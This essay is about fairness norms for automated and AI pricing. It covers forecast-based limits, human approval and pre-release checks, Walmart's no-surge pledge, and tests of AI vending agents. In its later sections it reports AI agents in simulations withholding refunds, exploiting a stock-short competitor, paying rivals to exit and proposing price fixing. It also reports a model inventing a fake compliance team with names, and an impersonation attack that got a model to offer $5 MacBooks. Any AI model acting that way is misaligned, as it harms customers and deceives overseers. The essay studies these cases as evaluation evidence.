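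A small error in the forecast changes the penalty only slightly, but it can change whether the hard limit blocks an increase. The earlier estimate for a store that ends a $5 shovel discount was 57 percent, with a range from 44 to 70. At 57 percent, the hard limit blocks the increase. The penalty allows it, because the $250 gain from 50 shovels exceeds the $228 penalty. If the true share is 70 percent, the penalty should have been $280, and the mistake costs the owner $30 by her own accounting.

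That favors the penalty only if $400 is about right, and the owner knows much less about that number than about the share who will object. She can estimate the share by surveying a few hundred people in a week, but the catalog experiment took 28 months to put a dollar figure on lost goodwill. She doesn't need that figure to set a limit. An owner who thinks the program has no authority to break the norm would choose a limit anyway, since she thinks a breach would be wrong even if it lost her no business.

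A limit based on a forecast becomes weaker when a program searches through many prices. Suppose the program may not make an increase if the forecast is that 50 percent or more of people would object. Suppose also that 60 percent would object to each of 20 possible increases, and that the forecasts typically miss by about 7 points in either direction. Each increase then has about an 8 percent chance of being wrongly allowed. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is allowed is about 80 percent. The program will then charge that price, because it is the only profitable one available. The owner can reduce the risk by lowering the limit to, say, 40 percent, but the program would then block more increases that people would accept.

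### Asking a person

The program can also leave uncertain cases to the owner, for example by using the forecast's margin of error. It holds the price if the whole range is above 50 percent and may raise it if the whole range is below 50 percent. If the range includes 50 percent, the program holds the price until the owner decides.

For the original snow shovel increase, the range is roughly 75 to 89 percent, so the price stays the same. For the lettuce whose wholesale cost had risen, it is about 13 to 29 percent, so the price can go up. For ending the shovel discount, it is 44 to 70 percent, so the owner decides. She may remember that the store has charged $15 for six winters, in which case few of her regular customers will think of $20 as the normal price.

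The margin of error covers only chance differences in who answered the survey, not situations that nobody thought to include, such as the flood that strands families at the inn. The program should therefore also check with the innkeeper when conditions look unlike anything in its records. For example, if forty bookings arrive within an hour on a slow Tuesday, it should hold the rate and telephone the innkeeper, even if it has no information about the flood.

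A large seller can refer only a small share of its prices to a person for review. Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026) reports that, according to Kieran Shanahan, the chief operating officer of Walmart's US business, a store may receive 2,000 to 3,000 price changes. If 5 percent of them were uncertain, someone would have to make 100 to 150 decisions, which would take up to five hours at two minutes each. But Walmart sets prices centrally, so one decision could cover many stores.

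TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) recommends human review of price changes above a set level of risk or value. Companies might prefer to review only large sums, but a threshold based on value alone would miss the snow shovel increase, because $250 is trivial for most companies even if 82 percent of people object.

Human approval can stop serious mistakes. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company, lets language models run vending machines in offices. Its *Safety Report* (2025) describes how people copied an employee's profile on the office messaging system and persuaded one of the models to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve the final purchase.

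A manager will easily catch a $5 MacBook, but one who sees only a proposed price and the expected extra revenue will probably approve a $20 snow shovel. People at Amazon and Instacart approved price tests that their customers hated. The approval request should therefore also include why demand has risen, what has happened to costs and how many people are likely to object. It would also help if the manager's bonus didn't depend on that week's revenue.

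### Checks before a price goes out

A seller can automatically block the most obvious breaches of fairness norms. The simplest check looks up what the store paid for the units on the shelf and for the previous batch, and limits any price increase to the difference. This applies the dual-entitlement inequality, with *c₀* and *c₁* taken from invoices. A seller with long-standing holiday rates would have to list them as exceptions.

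The reason has to come from the invoices, not the program's own explanation, at least when the program is a language model. An Andon Labs employee asked one vending machine's model, gpt-oss-20b, who made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The model's answer described a nonexistent pricing team that included a compliance officer and had at least two members review every change. When he asked for names, the model generated four.

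Another check excludes data that reveal how much a buyer depends on the seller, such as a tenant's new job nearby. Even without the obvious data, other data such as zip codes and competitors' locations can carry the same information. To detect this, a tester can give the program records of a hot day and a cool day with the same costs and see whether it charges more on the hot day.

The owner still needs the excluded facts to forecast disapproval, because people judge an increase partly by whether the buyer can wait or go elsewhere. The owner must therefore give information about the highway closure to the software that checks prices and withhold it from the software that proposes them.

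A firm can also ask whether it could publicly state its reason for an increase. The person who proposed the increase is a poor judge of this, as Coca-Cola's chairman was. Someone outside the pricing department should read the reason as a customer would, and the firm should then survey people about the whole plan, including the explanation, before announcing it.

The table applies these checks to Coca-Cola's hot-weather price and to the lunchtime increase that people feared from Wendy's.

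| Check | Coca-Cola, hot weather | Wendy's, lunchtime increase |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a recorded cost reason? | Fails, because heat barely changes the cost of a can | Fails, because the ingredients cost the same at noon |
| Does the program lack data on buyers' dependence? | Fails, because the thermometer is there to detect thirst | Probably fails, because many people can eat only at lunchtime |
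| Could the firm state its reason in public? | Fails, because "you want it more" is the reason people reject | Fails, because the company disowned any such increase |
| Would a survey support the plan? | Probably fails, judging by the snow shovel and umbrella answers | Probably fails, because most people in one survey equated dynamic pricing with price gouging |

Discounting the existing $6 burger price in slow hours would pass the cost check and probably the others. If Wendy's had applied these checks, it would have had to decide which plan it meant before its chief executive mentioned dynamic pricing to investors.

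The two episodes are as weak a test of these checks as they were of the dual-entitlement rule. A better trial would run the checks alongside a real pricing system for a few months without blocking any increases. Researchers would ask customers about random samples of the increases the checks would have blocked and those they would have allowed. If customers thought 20 of 50 blocked increases were fair, the seller could estimate how many acceptable increases it would give up by enforcing the checks.

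### Walmart's promise

Some companies have turned parts of the norm into a public rule. On September 25, 2026, as Walmart was replacing paper price tags with digital labels, its chief executive, John Furner, published a letter saying that the company does not set different prices based on who the customer is or the time of day, "and we won't." He wrote that Walmart would never charge more because people were shopping "on a hot afternoon or in a sudden rush for an item" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *As Walmart expands digital shelf labels, CEO says prices won't depend on*).

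Furner also writes in the letter that prices sometimes rise because an item costs more to buy or transport, and that Walmart lowers them when it can pass savings along, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart CEO Says No to Personalized Pricing* (2026). This is nearly the same rule as dual entitlement.

Walmart had been less definite in June, when Shanahan told reporters that charging different prices in different situations was "not our approach," but that he was "loath to say never." He said store managers can sometimes lower a price for up to a few weeks to match a competitor, but did not mention a similar power to raise one.

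Walmart's *Pricing* rejects surge pricing because it would undermine customers' trust, a reason similar to Okun's. Modern Retail reports that Kroger, another large grocer, has also said it does not surge prices based on demand.

Walmart's detailed answers to customers' questions are narrower than the letter. In *Low prices. Quality goods. Always*, Walmart says it does not use digital labels or AI to "automatically" raise prices "simply because" short-term demand, weather or an event makes people want a product more. It also rules out basing prices on a customer's inferred urgency or estimated willingness to pay, but lists inventory, availability and seasonality among the ordinary reasons for prices to vary. Under these terms, software could not raise the price of shovels the morning after a storm, but a manager at headquarters could perhaps approve a higher price for the whole winter. The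 dual-entitlement rule would forbid that increase unless shovels also cost more to supply in winter.

The answers cover only "Walmart-controlled" prices, not those set by independent sellers on the company's website. Target's experience with Instacart suggests that customers may not notice who set a price. James (2026), in *Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns*, reports that some people think a Walmart patent leaves open the possibility of practices the letter rules out, though a company can own a patent without using it.

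A public promise makes a breach more damaging, because a customer who catches Walmart charging more on a hot afternoon can quote its chief executive. Outsiders can check part of the promise by recording prices for the same items in the morning and afternoon on hot and cool days, but without seeing supplier invoices they can't tell whether a slower increase reflected higher costs.

According to ConsumerAffairs' *Walmart rules out personalized pricing as digital shelf labels spread*, Walmart said that employees would continue to oversee pricing and that it would test its technology against the commitments. Walmart's answers to customers include no results from such tests. TechRepublic also cites no trial of its recommended controls in a working pricing system. It is therefore unclear how many unfair prices these checks catch and how many fair ones they block.

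### Shopkeepers that know the norm

A seller might hope to let a language model run the shop without penalties or limits, because the model's training text covers price gouging. Andon Labs has tested models as agents that order stock, answer customers and set prices themselves.

The early agents erred in the customers' favor. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines, which had used six language models and served more than 500 people. No agent made a meaningful profit. One, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 credits for $1 each and offered a customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 during a "happy hour." Andon Labs thinks that developers train these models to be helpful chatbots, not to run a business. The instructions for a similar machine in Anthropic's office were fairly mild, telling the model to "generate profits" by stocking popular products (Willison,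 2025, *Project Vend*).

Vending-Bench 2, a later test by Andon Labs, is entirely simulated. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year, in which some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The only score is the final amount of money, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The prompt includes an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximize the bank balance after a year. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with one another.

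With this prompt, newer models treated customers much worse. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ended with just over $8,000 on average. Claude World reports that the model's end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

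Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. In one run, Opus 5 wrote that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty. A conventional program also ignores whatever has no clear penalty, but it doesn't write down the reason. The totals don't show how many valid complaints each model received, so Opus 5 may have had fewer refunds to pay, but better products alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

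Paying refunds doesn't seem to have been a serious handicap. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena round of July 24 with about $7,400, compared with about $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run. (TechRepublic reports a record balance of $11,182 in the competitive test, but TechFeed says Opus 5 earned it in the version without competitors.) Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the solo version, so the models missed out on far more than they saved on refunds.

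Some agents also took advantage of trading partners with few alternatives. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that when a competitor called Owen ran short of stock, Opus 4.6 wrote that he "needs stock badly" and that it could profit from this. It sold him KitKats for $1.75 each, a markup of 75 percent. Its reasoning resembles that of the landlord who raised the rent because his tenant couldn't easily move. The markup itself is unremarkable, since the department store in the rug survey routinely charged twice its costs. Blockworks also describes a model that paid competitors to leave a market and raised its prices once it had no competition, which is worse than the drugstore taking advantage of a competitor's closure.

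Knowing a rule didn't reliably stop the models from breaking it. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 noted that fixing prices with competitors might violate US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Models in the simulation could report problems to a management address, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. A pricing program that refers doubtful cases to a manager who never answers would be no better protected.

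A model's behavior can get better or worse from one version to the next, so a seller who had checked one version would have to check its replacement too. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that Andon Labs had reported in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as a step back toward the earlier ones.

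The prompt makes all this conduct harder to interpret. An honest person may bluff in a board game, and a model told to do whatever it takes in a simulated business may likewise be doing what the game calls for. But owners do write careless instructions, and a model whose good behavior depends on its own standards ought to keep to them anyway, as a decent clerk would. Still, "whatever it takes" goes well beyond telling a clerk to get the best rates he can, so these results are better evidence of how models respond to extreme instructions than to ordinary ones.

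Andon Labs could separate the effects by running the same models with one added sentence that forbids raising prices merely because buyers have few alternatives. A separate test described by TechRepublic gives some reason to expect a difference. In that test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior in every model tested.

### Giving a model a moral objective

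Other researchers have changed the objective itself and measured the prices that followed. For Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, the starting point was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They trained one version on the choices of a purely self-interested player in simple economic games. They trained another on the choices of a player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. In its simplest form, such a player maximizes

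*(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)*

where *π* (pi) is the player's own payoff, *x* is what she does, *y* is what the other player does and *κ* (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the moral question.

The researchers then had the models set prices as one of two competing sellers. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its price alone. When the prompt emphasized competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, the original GPT-4o charged slightly more and the moral version charged significantly less. When the prompt encouraged high prices, all three charged more than the competitive price. GPT-4o came close to the monopoly price, and the moral version charged the least. The moral version's prices also changed least between the two prompts, which is useful for an owner who can't foresee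 every instruction.

The formula doesn't explain this result if the two sellers are the only players in it. Suppose two bakers would both earn more if both charged $6 than if both charged $4. A baker who asks what would happen if everyone did as she does would choose $6, because the question leaves out customers. The training may have made the model give more weight to other people's interests in general, including customers'. A seller who wants a fair price should probably include customers' interests explicitly in the objective.

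*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied services that buyers can't judge for themselves, such as car repairs. In each simulated market, four sellers competed for four buyers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all eight. On average, half the problems were big and half were small. A thorough repair cost the seller 6 and fixed either kind, while a cheap one cost 2 and fixed only the small kind. Sellers could charge for the thorough repair but do the cheap one, leaving a big problem unsolved. The researchers gave some sellers no objective and told others to be self-interested, to dislike unequal outcomes or to care about everyone's total gain. They ran 50 single-round markets and 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination of conditions.

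Sellers with no stated objective cheated buyers when they could, much like the self-interested ones. In the single-round markets, a dislike of inequality or a concern for the total gain nearly eliminated dishonesty. Over 16 rounds, sellers who disliked inequality almost never left a problem unsolved, but more often carried out expensive repairs that buyers didn't need. Those who cared about the total gain put buyers first, and in the single-round markets they charged ruinously low prices, so a shop owner who used that objective might please her customers but go out of business.

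Low prices did not guarantee fair treatment. In the longer markets, the self-interested sellers and those without an objective gradually lowered their prices but kept cheating. Buyers looked mostly at the price and gave little thought to what the seller stood to gain by cheating them. A hard limit on price increases would have allowed this behavior, since these sellers weren't raising prices.

Neither experiment tested the norm about price increases directly. The researchers varied the sellers' objectives and the rules of the market, but not whether a price rose because of higher costs or higher demand. A direct test would give each model the snow shovel case, where demand rises, and the lettuce case, where costs rise, and check whether a moral objective prevents the shovel increase while still allowing the lettuce increase.

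### Shops without customers

A simulation can repeatedly put a model in a situation where its objective rewards a tactic that breaks a norm, with hundreds of trials run at little cost and without harming anyone. It can show whether the model uses the tactic and whether changing the prompt makes a difference. This is enough to rule out the idea that a model will follow a norm merely because it has read about it.

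A simulation can't show what the tactic would cost a real seller. Simulated customers get angry, warn their friends or stay away for two years only if the designers include such behavior, and nobody has good enough data to say how much of it to include. If unpaid refunds have no consequences in the simulation, a model that maximizes money won't pay refunds, and a high score won't show whether the strategy would work in a real shop.

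Andon Labs' agents were generous when they ran real machines and ruthless in simulations, but this doesn't show that models behave better with real people, because the simulated tests used newer models and a more extreme prompt. The real customers were also unusual, since many worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents several times a day. Customers could also bargain with the shopkeeper in an office chat, whereas someone at a vending machine in a park can only pay the price or leave.

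Andon Labs has since signed a three-year lease on a retail space in San Francisco for another test, Blockworks reports. If ordinary shoppers use it, the company could record which of them return after a price increase. It would still need to vary the reason for the increase to find out whether those who stayed away were following the fairness norm or looking for a cheaper snack.
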